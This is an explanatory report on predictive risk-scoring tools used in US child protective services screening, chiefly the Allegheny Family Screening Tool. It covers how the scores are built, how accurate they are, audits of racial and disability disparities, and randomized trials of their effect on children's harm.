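# Predictive risk tools in child welfare and the low-tech alternatives proposed by affected parents and workers

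## How a report about a family becomes an investigation

Child protective services (CPS) are the US government agencies that receive reports of child abuse and neglect, investigate families, and can ask a court to remove children from their homes. Over roughly the past decade, some of these agencies have adopted predictive risk models, which are statistical models trained on past government records. They score a reported family by the likelihood of a later event, usually the removal of a child. The most studied is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked 35 people whether such tools should exist. The participants had been investigated by CPS or worked in or around it, and most opposed the tools. Many of the changes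 participants proposed needed little or no technology, such as choosing caseworkers more carefully and training them better.

Agencies and their critics both focus mainly on the early decision about whether to investigate a report. Workers often make this decision within minutes and without having met the child.

### The path of one referral

Suppose a teacher notices that a seven-year-old has worn the same dirty clothes all week and says nobody is home at night. The teacher is a mandated reporter, someone legally required to report suspected abuse or neglect, and so calls the county's child protection hotline. This report is called a referral. Professionals such as teachers made over 70% of the referrals that agencies took up in 2023, according to Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise*. Police and school staff made more than half of the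 professionals' referrals.

A hotline worker writes down the allegation and tries to establish who lives in the home. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), the county's screening staff check the caller's account against official data, add anyone else in the household, and look up each name in the county's data warehouse. The warehouse links records from 21 sources, including child protection files, publicly funded mental health and drug treatment, and jail bookings, according to the department's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The worker then knows what the caller saw, what the caller suspects, and whatever the old records contain.

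The next step is screening, the decision to investigate the referral (screen it in) or not (screen it out). Who decides varies by place. In Allegheny County, a call screener gathers the material and makes a recommendation, which a supervisor can overrule. *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar model in Larimer County, Colorado, where most referrals wait for a team meeting the next weekday morning. Three or four teams meet each day, each with about five social workers and at least one supervisor. One member looks up a data source while another types the main points into a shared document, and then the team discusses the case and decides.

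A referral can fail at this stage because the caller described nothing that counts as abuse or neglect, gave too little information to act on, or reached the wrong agency. Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate the most serious allegations immediately. For the rest, which the state calls general protective services referrals, the county decides whether to investigate. These made up about three-quarters of Allegheny County's referrals in 2017.

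The Larimer teams screened in about 30% of the referrals in the study. For some of the others, the agency sent a family visitor, offered voluntary services or passed the matter to the police. In the remaining cases nobody contacted the family, and Grimon and Mills note that such families often never learn that anyone reported them. A parent who doesn't know about the report avoids an investigation but has no chance to correct mistakes in the record, which workers may read when the next call comes in.

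If the team screens the referral in, an investigator visits the home and speaks with the child, the suspected adult and the person who called. This visit is probably the first that many parents hear of the report. In Larimer County, the investigator has 60 days to complete safety and risk forms, decides whether to substantiate (confirm) any allegation, and can recommend voluntary services, mandatory services or, in extreme situations, removing the child. Many agencies also have a gentler track called alternative response. A worker assesses the family and offers help if the parent agrees, but doesn't rule on whether maltreatment took place.

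A judge must approve removal into foster care, or placement, and in Allegheny County the parents, the children and the county all have attorneys by then. Agencies mostly use predictive models at screening, before these legal protections apply. At that stage there is no judge or lawyer, the family has no say, and the agency has the least information.

### How many families this reaches

CPS agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in federal fiscal year 2024, or 59.3 for every 1,000 children. They accepted, or "screened in," 47.1% of them, a little over two million. These figures come from the latest federal report, as cited in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), a commentary from a blog critical of recent moves to shrink the system. The share screened in has fallen steadily from 57.6% in 2017.

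Of the children who then received an investigation or an alternative response, agencies recorded 15.8% (532,228) as victims of abuse or neglect and found the allegations unsubstantiated for 56.2%. Most of the remainder were on the alternative track or were siblings who were not the subject of any allegation. Neglect, meaning a caregiver's failure to provide needed care, accounted for 65.4% of the victims and physical abuse for 15.7%, according to *The Nation's Children* (2026), a fact sheet from the Child Welfare League of America (CWLA).

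Many more children are investigated at some point in childhood than in any single year. Hyunil Kim and colleagues estimated that 37% of US children, and 53% of Black children, are the subject of an investigation before they turn 18, as reported in Washington University in St. Louis' *1 in 3 children investigated for abuse/neglect by 18*. They took the rates at each age in federal records from 2003 to 2014 and calculated how likely a child would be to be investigated by 18 if those rates applied throughout childhood. The figure may be somewhat lower for a child born now, since the number of children who receive an investigation or alternative response in a year fell from 47.8 per 1,000 in 2018 to 40.6 in 2024.

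These numbers all depend on how agencies work as well as on what happens in families. Hawaii recorded 19.2 referrals per 1,000 children in 2024 and Vermont recorded 169.1, partly because Vermont's hotline also takes calls about truancy and delinquency. Maine's rate of confirmed victims was more than ten times New Jersey's, and Child Welfare Monitor reasonably doubts that Maine has ten times the abuse. Pennsylvania received 176,496 general protective services reports in 2024 and 41,070 reports of the more serious kind. The federal data include none of the general reports, so they omit most of the referrals that Allegheny County's model was designed to help sort.

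### Two ways to get it wrong

Screening can miss a child in danger. In November 2023 first responders in Louisville, Kentucky, found an 8-year-old girl who weighed 22 pounds and had nearly died of neglect. A year earlier, according to *Kentucky officials missed chances to help a Louisville girl* (Ladd, 2026), the state's CPS had screened out a report from someone who worried about her past infections and thought nobody was bathing her properly. A companion article, *Kentucky kids are dying even after officials learn they're at risk* (Ladd, 2026), found that Kentucky screens out about half of the reports it receives, and that every year dozens of children with an earlier screened-out report die or nearly die.

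The call about the girl concerned infections and washing, though in hindsight it reads as a warning. An agency that investigated every such call would enter many homes where nobody was starving a child. The same difficulty arises more widely in California, where Grimon and Mills calculated that most children whom investigators confirmed as victims for the first time between 2014 and 2019 had been the subject of an earlier report that nobody investigated. That figure is troubling, but it doesn't show that each earlier decision was a mistake, since the maltreatment may have begun later in some of these families.

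The opposite error is to investigate or separate a family without need. American law treats this as a serious harm in itself. In an essay that Laris published in *Weekly Wonk* (2026), Jill Duerr Berrick cites a line of Supreme Court decisions that protect parents' authority over their children's upbringing, and concludes that intrusion into a family needs strong justification.

It is hard to say how often agencies investigate families needlessly. The cases of 56.2% of children ended as unsubstantiated, which means only that the investigator did not confirm the allegation. The allegation may still have been true, because adults lie and babies can't describe what happened to them. Research that Child Welfare Monitor cites found that a hotline report predicts later reports and a child's later development almost as well as a confirmed report does. An agency also can't conclude that a child was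 safe because it screened out the referral. It learns of a missed danger only if somebody calls again, or the child reaches a hospital or dies.

If the quality of judgment stays the same, reducing one kind of error increases the other. An agency that lowers its threshold for investigating will find more children in danger but also investigate more families who needed no visit. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect. Child welfare policy tends to swing between lower thresholds, usually justified as child safety, and higher ones, usually justified as family preservation. To reduce both errors at once, an agency has to get better at telling which children are in danger. A statistical score might do that, but so might a more skilled screener or a second phone call to the school.

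Kentucky screens reports with a standard questionnaire, and its process has drawn both complaints. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, a memorandum that the legislature's staff completed in October 2026, lists among the common criticisms that the intake process does not link repeated reports and that the neglect screening does not distinguish poverty from neglect.

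### Who gets investigated

The gap between 53% of Black children and 37% of all children could have several causes. Black children might face more danger on average, people might report their families more readily, or workers might respond to the same facts with more suspicion. There is evidence for at least the first and third. In the comparison group of their Colorado experiment, where workers had no model to consult, Grimon and Mills found that Black, Hispanic and low-income children suffered more harm, as measured by hospital records. They also found that workers investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after allowing for differences in underlying risk. Only 4% of the children in the study were Black, so this result needs some caution. But Allegheny County saw the same pattern on a larger scale. Before the AFST, its screeners investigated Black children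 more often than white children among referrals with the highest estimated risk, a difference of 10.6 percentage points, according to research summarized by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

Income comes into these cases largely through allegations of neglect. Neglect covers failing to protect a child from danger or to meet the child's medical or developmental needs, so a parent who can't afford childcare, heating or a doctor can look much like one who doesn't care. Many legislators and agency heads now believe that a large share of hotline calls are really about poverty, and some states have set up separate "warmlines" for such calls. Child Welfare Monitor argues that this belief is an ideology that leaves maltreated children unprotected. The national counts can't settle the dispute because they record how agencies classified each case and include no independent measure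 of what happened in the home.

### What agencies wanted from a model

Allegheny County gives the fullest account of why it uses a predictive tool, and its first reason is the volume of referrals. Its call center took 15,768 referrals in 2017. As of April 2019 it had 23 screener positions, with as few as four people working on a weekend evening, and a typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes to process. By 2024 the county was making more than 80 screening decisions a day. Its rules required screeners to review all the relevant history, but the county's department concedes that screeners could not efficiently find, read and make sense of every available record.

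The second reason is that different screeners reached different decisions. When researchers ran the new model on old referrals, they found that screeners had turned away one in four of the children with the highest scores. Of the high-scoring children who were turned away, nine in ten were referred again within two years. Of those who were investigated, half were in foster care within two years. Screeners had also sent investigators to 48% of the lowest-scoring cases, and 1% of those investigated led to a placement.

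In those figures, "highest" and "lowest" risk are the model's own categories, and a later referral or placement is not the same as abuse. An investigation may also bring a family useful help without any removal. Even so, the 48% and the 1% together make it hard to conclude that the screeners were using their limited visits where they mattered most.

Stapleton and colleagues also list child deaths and racial bias among the problems that led agencies to deploy models. They report that supporters expect models to be more accurate, more consistent and fairer than workers. The expectation of fairness is the most contested. Critics reply that the models still discriminate and make too many errors. Some hold that CPS exists chiefly to police poor, Black and Indigenous families, in which case better predictions would only make the policing more efficient.

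Child welfare agencies had other ways to guide workers' judgment before predictive models arrived. One is the checklist, a fixed list of weighted questions that a worker answers by hand to rate risk. The best known, Structured Decision Making, is used in some version in about two-thirds of states. Another is the practice model, such as Signs of Safety, which guides how workers talk with families and reason about safety but gives no statistical score. A predictive risk model calculates its score from records the government already holds, without a questionnaire. Allegheny County used no assessment tool before 2016, so its figures from before the AFST show how screeners did with a large database and their own judgment, but not how they would have done with a checklist, more training or fewer calls to handle.

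## How a child welfare risk score is built and what it predicts

After a screener in Allegheny County enters everyone named in a referral, the AFST calculates a score from 1 to 20 using records the county already holds on them. A high score means that children with similar records often entered foster care within two years. The developers chose which records to use, which later event to predict, and how to turn a probability into something a busy screener could read, and those choices partly determine which families get high scores.

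Rhema Vaithianathan, a health economist at Auckland University of Technology in New Zealand, led the university team that built the AFST. Vaithianathan's research centre later built similar tools for Douglas County and Larimer County in Colorado, so the three designs have a lot in common.

### The records that go in

The most detailed account, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), covers the tool's second version, which replaced the first in November 2018. Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records from 2010 to 2014, each covering one child on one referral, but built and tested the model on only the 45,801 records from referrals the county had investigated. The county now scores everyone in referrals where it can choose whether to investigate, so the model's accuracy is less certain for the kinds of families whose referrals screeners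 usually rejected.

The final model uses 126 of the 451 variables in each record. Many describe earlier contact with CPS, such as the number of referrals about the child in the past 90 days, or whether anyone had reported the alleged perpetrator before. Others come from the county jail and the juvenile probation office, such as the number of months a parent spent in jail in the last year. Birth records supply the mother's age, education and marital status, whether she smoked before the pregnancy, and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. The model also uses a poverty rate and whether the call came in the morning. It does not use race, though several of these records are much more common for Black families.

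The score depends little on the details of the call. If a teacher reports that a child wears dirty clothes and is alone at night, the model uses only the category of the allegation, such as neglect. The Colorado models don't use even the category. Grimon and Mills report that most of the Larimer model's predictive power comes from the household's past involvement with CPS, and 71% of the children in their study had such a history. Before the experiment, the county's workers practised on examples that showed the limits of the score. For example, a child with no CPS history may be the subject of a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the county to investigate whatever the model predicts. Another child may have a long history and a high score even though the new call describes nothing that the law counts as abuse or neglect.

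### From records to a number between 1 and 20

The current design uses logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. The computer multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results to get a total, z, and converts that total into a probability:

z = starting value + (weight 1 × variable 1) + (weight 2 × variable 2) + …

probability of placement = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

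Here e is a constant, about 2.718, and the second line converts any total into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose, with invented weights, that a child's total starts at −2.5, a probability of 8%. A referral in the past 90 days adds 0.7 and raises the probability to 14%. If the mother has a college degree, the total falls by 0.4 and the probability drops to 10%. The weights describe correlations in the old records and don't show that a mother's education, or a father's month in jail, caused the outcome.

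With 451 variables, some will seem to predict placement by coincidence. The developers dealt with this by using a variant of logistic regression called LASSO. Ordinary logistic regression picks the weights that best fit past outcomes, while LASSO picks the weights that minimize the misfit plus a penalty, which is a constant times the combined size of the weights. A variable keeps a weight only if it improves the fit by more than that weight adds to the penalty. Otherwise its weight is exactly zero, which removes it from the model. To set the constant, the developers divided the training records into ten parts, built the model on nine, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test.

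The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, not the predicted probability behind it. The developers ranked the children in their test data by predicted probability and divided the ranking into 20 equal groups, so a score of 20 means a probability as high as that of the top 5% of those children. Risk rises very unevenly with the score. In Larimer County, the predicted chance of placement is under 0.5% for a child who scores 1, 14% for a child who scores 15, and 48% for a child who scores 20. In Allegheny County's test data, about 55% of children with a score of 20 entered foster care within two years, so even the highest score doesn't mean that placement is nearly certain.

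Each family gets the highest score of any child on the referral. The top three scores should cover about 15% of children, but about 24% of referrals met Version 2's definition of high risk, because one high-scoring child is enough to qualify a referral. For these referrals, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" label instead of a number.

### Which version is in use

The first version of the AFST, which launched in August 2016, combined two models. One predicted placement within two years, and the other predicted whether somebody would report the child again within two years if the county didn't investigate. The screener saw the highest score that either model gave to any child on the referral.

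The developers dropped the re-referral model in Version 2. Families in custody disputes could score highly just because the same complaint was reported to the hotline repeatedly, and predictions of future referrals overrepresented Black children. The re-referral scores also added nothing to the placement scores when the developers checked both against hospital injuries.

The developers also removed the data on public benefits, such as food assistance, because the county's records had changed and no longer matched those used to build the model. They removed most of the mental health and drug treatment variables for a similar reason. They added birth records. They also added the category of allegation, because screeners had always relied heavily on it and might not trust a score that left it out.

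Version 3 appears to be the one in use now. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (2026), Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, two of whom helped build the tool, call it the most recent version. Version 3 again includes variables for diagnoses of mental and behavioral disorders, according to *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit by Gerchick and colleagues at the American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group.

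The public record is less clear about when the county adopted Version 3 and what else it contains. Rittenhouse and colleagues date it to July 2019, but the auditors write that in July 2021 the county was still using an update of Version 2, which the auditors call V2.1. The accounts may differ because they use different names for the same updates. Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (2023) reports that the county said it had removed birth records from the tool, but the 2026 article still lists them among the inputs.

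### How often the score is right

The usual summary of accuracy is the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who later entered foster care than to a randomly chosen child who didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The developers first reported an AUC of 0.77 to 0.78 for Version 1, then concluded that this was too high. Some children in the data used to test the model had siblings in the data used to build it, which made the test too easy. For Version 2 they kept children from the same referral together and got 0.76 overall, 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children. Two more complex methods, random forests and XGBoost, did about as well. Without the LASSO penalty used in Version 2, logistic regression reached only 0.64.

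Other figures for Allegheny County are lower. Grimon and Mills cite a 2019 internal county report that put the AUC at 0.72, but they don't give the version, and the auditors calculated 0.74 for V2.1. The Larimer model reached 0.76 with a narrower set of records, although its developers trained it on about 500,000 child-referrals from across Colorado. All of these models rank children moderately well. At 0.76, the model puts a pair of children in the wrong order about one time in four.

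A county can't tell from an AUC how many of its high-risk families will lose a child to foster care. In a hypothetical county, 1,000 children are referred and 100 of them later enter care. The tool flags 150 children as high risk, including 45 of those 100. So 105 of the 150 flagged children (70%) never enter care, and the tool misses 55 of the 100 who do.

That is still much better than chance, since 150 children picked at random would include only about 15 of the 100. But a tool that flagged nobody would classify 900 of the 1,000 children correctly, compared with about 840 for this one. The share of correct predictions is therefore a poor way to judge a tool when the outcome is uncommon.

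The real figures for Version 2 are better than the invented ones. In the test data, the tool flagged 23.8% of referrals. A child entered care within two years in 47.6% of the flagged referrals, according to the developers' table, though their text gives a figure of around 43%. By either figure, more than half of the flagged referrals did not lead to a placement. The tool also failed to flag nearly half of all referrals that did lead to one.

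These results depend partly on how common placement was in the test data. The table implies that about 21% of the referrals ended in placement, double the rate in the invented county. The rate was this high because the data covered only families the county had investigated. Placement is less common among all referrals, so the proportion of false alarms is probably higher in everyday use.

Some of these false alarms may have been justified, because the test measures only whether the child entered care. A family counts as wrongly flagged even if the investigator missed abuse and the child stayed home.

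### Whether placement can stand in for harm

Agencies want to know which children are in danger, but they rarely observe danger directly. The developers therefore used a proxy, a recorded event that stands in for danger. They chose placement, according to Grimon and Mills, because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's files, though workers have some discretion over it.

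Placement reflects what the agency and the court did, which may not match the danger to the child. A boy whose father beats him counts in the training data as safe at home if nobody discovers the abuse, and a girl whom an overcautious investigator takes from a safe home counts as a child in danger. Random errors of this sort would only make the predictions less accurate. But if workers remove children more readily from one group of families, the model will tend to give that group higher scores for the same amount of danger.

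Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a Michigan study by Baron and colleagues, which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in placement than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They also cite research suggesting that differences in actual risk, many of them linked to poverty, are probably a primary driver of racial gaps in CPS contact. Both can be true, in which case a model that predicts placement would reproduce both the real differences in risk and the unequal treatment, and the score would not distinguish between them.

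The auditors also worry that the tool could influence the data used to train later versions. A high score makes an investigation more likely, an investigation can lead to a removal, and the removal then becomes data for the next version. This can't have affected Version 2, because its developers stopped tracking outcomes in July 2016, the month before the AFST launched, but it could affect any model the county trains on later records.

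The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home, but the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

Defenders of the tool reply that placement requires a judge. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services describes the predicted outcome as safety problems so significant that a judge will order the child's removal. Court approval presumably does weed out some weak cases, and it makes placement a more serious event than a repeat referral, which takes only a phone call. But judges rule only on the families the agency brings to them. They can't add children the agency never found, and if the agency brings some kinds of family to court more readily than others, judges see a skewed selection.

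The developers' better reply uses evidence from outside the child welfare system. They linked the county's referrals to records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use, and compared children on high-risk referrals with the rest. After the referral, the high-risk group's odds of a hospital visit were 1.73 times the other group's for an injury, 1.46 times for an abusive injury, and 1.71 times for what the researchers classed as suicide. These results would be hard to explain if the score measured only how the agency treats families.

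Child Welfare Monitor's *Using algorithms in child welfare* (2023) complains that the media and child welfare leaders have ignored the hospital findings. It quotes the commentator Dee Wilson, who points out that the highest-risk 5% of children had ten times the rate of abusive injury, self-harm and suicide of the lowest-risk half. That ratio is far larger than 1.46, probably because it compares the two ends of the scale. The county's high-risk label covers about a quarter of referrals, so the smaller figure is closer to the distinction screeners are asked to act on.

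The developers also tested whether the score predicted cancer, which it shouldn't if it measures maltreatment, because maltreatment doesn't cause cancer. Across all children, the link with cancer was too weak to distinguish from chance. But among non-Black children, the high-risk group had 1.68 times the odds of a cancer visit, slightly more than the 1.60 for abusive injury. Childhood cancer is rare and the estimate is imprecise, but the result undermines the developers' conclusion that the tool identifies children at risk of "abuse-related injuries only". High scores may partly reflect worse general health or heavier use of this one hospital.

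The high-risk label also predicted abusive injury less strongly for Black children. It was associated with 23% higher odds of such an injury for them, compared with 60% for other children. When the developers tested the tool against placement instead, it looked slightly too lenient on Black children, because those it flagged entered care a little more often than other flagged children. Both results would make sense if CPS removes Black children at a lower level of danger, as it seems to in Michigan, but they don't prove this, because the hospital figures compare children only with others in the same racial group. They do show that a score can look less even-handed when tested against injury than when tested against placement.

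The score is a weak predictor of whether any single child will die or nearly die. In the Version 2 data, each extra point was associated with about 0.074 more deaths or near-deaths per 1,000 children, a difference of roughly 1.4 per 1,000 between the lowest score, 1, and the highest, 20.

The Colorado tools have passed similar checks. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) tested the scores against later referrals for severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents. Grimon and Mills used Colorado hospital records that the developers never saw, and found that children with higher scores in Larimer County went on to suffer more harm, with a consistent pattern across racial and income groups. So the scores contain information about danger as well as about agency behavior. But the Larimer County results can't settle whether the same score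 means the same danger for Black and white children in Allegheny County, because few children in Larimer County are Black, while about half of all referrals in Allegheny County involve a Black child.

### What the 2023 audit changed and found

The ACLU auditors asked how much the results depended on choices the developers had presented as technical. The county gave them the model's weights, roughly the same 2010 to 2014 records the developers used, and three months of live data from early 2021. The auditors recalculated the scores under different rules and retrained the model without certain variables.

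One of those choices was to give the whole household the score of its highest-scoring child. The auditors imagine a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The hotline report concerns only the 5-year-old, but the screener sees a high-risk family. When the auditors scored children individually, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. Under the household rule with its high-risk label, the tool marked 33% of Black households and 20% of other households as high risk. Family size didn't explain the gap, because Black households scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children.

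It is reasonable to assess every child on a referral, since a danger to one may also threaten the others, and the county's staff had to do so before the AFST existed. But that policy doesn't require a single score, and the Larimer tool lists each child's score, though it shows the highest most prominently. The auditors also point out that the developers mostly reported accuracy for individual children, while screeners use one result per household. When the auditors measured the tool as screeners use it, they sometimes found a lower AUC, more false alarms and wider racial gaps.

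They then tested whether juvenile probation records, the most contentious data, were worth including. About 27% of Black households had a member with such a record, compared with 9% of other households. Retraining the model without the probation data lowered its AUC from 0.739 to 0.737 and reduced the share of probation-affected families labelled high risk by over 10%.

Accuracy fell by the same tiny amount when the auditors removed all the "ever in" variables, which permanently mark a person for having been in jail or on juvenile probation, however long ago. Among referrals that named five or more people, the original model recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of the others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the "ever in" variables, the gap was 15.6 points.

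These results weaken the argument that a county needs every available record to protect children. So does the Larimer model, which did as well as Allegheny's with fewer kinds of data. But removing the variables left most of the racial gap in place. Records of poverty, jail and past CPS contact overlap heavily, so when one is removed, the others can supply much of the same information. The auditors also calculated what the tool would recommend, and supervisors can overrule those recommendations.

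The V2.1 variables relevant to families with disabled members recorded use of publicly funded behavioral health services, which cover mental health and drug treatment. The auditors found people in the data who were identical on every variable in the model except whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used these services. Those with the record scored between 0 and 3 points higher. The high-risk range starts at 18, so three points can move a family from 15 into it. A parent who pays for private therapy probably leaves no such record. As with the other variables, removing the behavioral health data hardly changed the AUC.

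The county has defended using such data without answering the audit itself. It told Fortune (2023) that data tied to disabilities can help predict removal, and that it had sometimes dropped such data when updating the tool. It told the Associated Press that parents with disabilities may need more support and services, and that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. Traci LaLiberte, a specialist in disability and child welfare at the University of Minnesota, told the AP that there is no evidence that disabled parents harm their children at higher rates. If LaLiberte is right, a disability could still predict removal, because CPS has a long record of distrusting disabled parents. The county's defence that the data are predictive therefore doesn't answer the objection that the model predicts removal rather than harm.

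The Associated Press also describes Lauren and Andrew Hackney, a couple with developmental disabilities. The county took their baby into foster care after she arrived at the hospital badly dehydrated. They suspect the AFST flagged them because of their disabilities. Neither they nor anyone outside the agency can check, because the county won't tell them their score and a starving infant might well have led to an investigation without the tool.

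The auditors asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when they published. The tool's designers didn't respond either, according to an ACLU of Florida summary. That March, a county spokesman declined to address the ACLU's criticisms when the Associated Press asked about them. In April 2024 the county published a 12-page review of recent research on the AFST and similar tools that doesn't include the audit.

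## What happens when screening workers see the score

Because workers can disregard the score, even an accurate tool may not protect children or spare families an investigation. To measure a tool's effect, researchers have to compare what happens when workers can see a score with what happens when they can't. The most reliable way is to choose at random which referrals come with a score, because the two groups of families should then be otherwise alike. Researchers have run trials like this in Larimer and Douglas Counties, Colorado, and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania.

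### The Larimer County trial

The Larimer trial gives the most direct evidence about children's safety, because Grimon and Mills could follow the children through hospital records. From November 2020 to March 2022, software randomly assigned each newly referred household to one of two groups. The screening team could look up the score for households in one group, while the same screen showed no score for those in the other. Households that were reported again stayed in their original group. The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals.

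In both groups, the county's usual teams discussed each referral until everyone agreed on a decision. When a score was available, one member, usually the supervisor, looked it up before the team deliberated. Managers encouraged teams to check the score but didn't require it. Teams wrote the score in their notes in 73% of the cases where they could see it, and they may have looked at it in others without writing it down.

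Teams investigated about 30% of the children with or without the score, but children in the score group later had 21% fewer hospital and emergency room visits for injuries, or about 132 per 1,000 children compared with 166. Grimon and Mills counted visits anywhere in Colorado. They started counting 30 days after the referral because an investigator may send a child to a doctor about an old problem.

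Injuries are only one sign of maltreatment, so Grimon and Mills also built a "harm index" from six counts:

- emergency, urgent and trauma visits
- injuries
- emergency visits that ordinary care might have prevented, such as some asthma attacks
- exposure to drugs or alcohol
- deliberate injuries, including self-harm
- maltreatment that a doctor recorded

The researchers measured how far each child's count was from the no-score group's average, in standard deviations (a measure of how widely children differ), and averaged the six results into an index. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the score group. Children who went into foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who didn't, so the effect was about a ninth of that gap.

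These results are encouraging but not conclusive. If the score made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap in injury visits at least this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.068), and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. The harm index just meets that standard (p = 0.046), but Grimon and Mills had registered the six separate measures before the trial, not the index. When they counted visits in any of the six categories, the drop was 13%, with a p-value of 0.100.

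The strongest result concerns the children who came to the most harm. About 1.5% of children in the no-score group were in the worst 1% of the whole sample on the harm index, compared with about 0.6% in the score group (p = 0.004). The difference is roughly 20 children, and Grimon and Mills had not registered this comparison either.

For 11% of the children in the score group, the team tried to look up the score but it was temporarily unavailable. Those children did no better than those in the no-score group, as one would expect if the benefit came from seeing the score. Grimon and Mills found no clear change in repeat referrals or removals, but the trial was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals.

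### How outcomes could improve when teams didn't follow the score

The teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see the score. A child who scored 18 was about as likely to get a visit as a child who scored 5, whether or not the team could see the score. This may be because many high-scoring families already had an open case or a recent investigation, so another visit might have added little. State law also sometimes requires or rules out an investigation whatever the score.

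The teams seem to have chosen better among families with similar scores. When they could see the score, the children they screened out later came to slightly less harm than those screened out without it, so the teams were probably better at recognizing who didn't need a visit. Investigators also found existing injuries on about 11% of the children they visited in the score group, compared with 6% in the other group.

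The teams' notes suggest how this happened. Teams that saw a score were a little more likely to mention siblings or custody, and to use words such as "new" and "prior" that distinguish recent events from old ones. The reduction in harm came almost entirely from difficult referrals, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills think the score spared workers from piecing together a long history, so they could concentrate on what had changed. Suppose two families have equally long records and both score 17. One caller repeats a complaint that the county has already investigated, while the other reports that a mother has just stopped her drug treatment. A team that quickly grasps both histories can see that the second call is more worrying.

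Grimon and Mills can't rule out that any prompt to think about family history would have helped, whatever score the screen showed. If so, a short written summary of each family's record might help about as much without a predictive model. The trial didn't test such a summary, so this is a guess.

### What the trial compared

Teams decided the referrals for both groups of families and had access to nearly all the information that the model used, so the trial measured the effect of adding a score to team decisions. It did not compare the score with better training, more staff or smaller caseloads, and it can't show whether a county would protect more children by spending its money on those instead. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years and $15,000 a year after that. Grimon and Mills compared this with the public cost of maltreatment, which they estimated at $62,500 or more per child,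 but they didn't estimate what the same money would achieve if spent on caseworkers.

Team size may have influenced the results. Most teams had four to six members, and on some measures the score narrowed the gaps between disadvantaged children and others more when the team was larger. But the county didn't assign team size at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. Grimon and Mills also couldn't detect any difference by team size in the overall reduction in harm.

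The tool's developers helped to run the trial. Vaithianathan's research centre supplied Grimon and Mills, who are university economists, with the scores and the record of which household was in which group. Grimon and Mills describe the trial as part of a research programme that Vaithianathan leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, another of the AFST's developers. A coding error by the centre disrupted the random assignment for some families. Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children whose original group the software had overwritten, and adjusted the analysis for the number of siblings. The hospital outcomes came from a separate source, so it is hard to see how the developers could have influenced them. But a result this close to the usual threshold needs repeating, preferably by people with no connection to the tool.

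### Results for Black children and other groups

In Larimer County, the estimates suggest that the score narrowed the gaps in harm between groups of children. The table shows how much more harm each group suffered than all other children when teams had no score, and how much that gap changed when teams had one.

| Group | Extra harm without the score (standard deviations) | Estimated change in the gap | p-value of the change |
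|---|---|---|---|
| Black children | 0.38 | −62% | 0.55 |
| Hispanic children | 0.18 | −82% | 0.16 |
| Girls | 0.09 | −80% | 0.10 |
| Children in families receiving food assistance | 0.11 | −55% | 0.17 |

None of the four changes is statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported that the changes were highly significant together, but Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to an error in their use of a statistical command. They now argue only that, for someone who started with no view either way, the data make it unlikely that the score widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income. They don't extend this claim to Black children, who made up only 4% of the sample.

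The effect on investigations of Black children was large but is based on very small numbers. Among children with below-median scores whose teams couldn't see the score, Black children were 43 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated, according to the paper's table (the figure in its text is 60). When teams could see the score, the gap almost disappeared. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison had as few as 23.

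The result also depends on how Grimon and Mills analyzed the data. It is statistically significant when they divide children into high and low scorers, but not when they use the full 1 to 20 scale, the analysis they had registered in advance. It also loses significance when they add information on race from hospital records. Among Black children at all score levels, investigations fell by an estimated 13 percentage points, which is not significant either. The score may well have helped workers notice that they were investigating low-risk Black families too readily, but testing this would require a county with many more Black families.

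### The other two trials

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a trial of similar size in Northampton County, which randomized 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors, who decide which cases need closer scrutiny, received a score alongside the usual records for only some referrals. With the score, children at the highest predicted risk were more likely to receive services or go into foster care, while little changed for lower-risk children. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and Baron and colleagues found no evidence that racial gaps widened.

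This supports the view that a score can improve decisions, but Northampton's score worked differently from Larimer County's. The Northampton supervisors responded to high scores by doing more, including removing more children. Those removals might explain some of the fall in later referrals, since a child in foster care no longer lives in the home that people were reporting. The fall in referrals also doesn't show whether the extra removals were good for the children.

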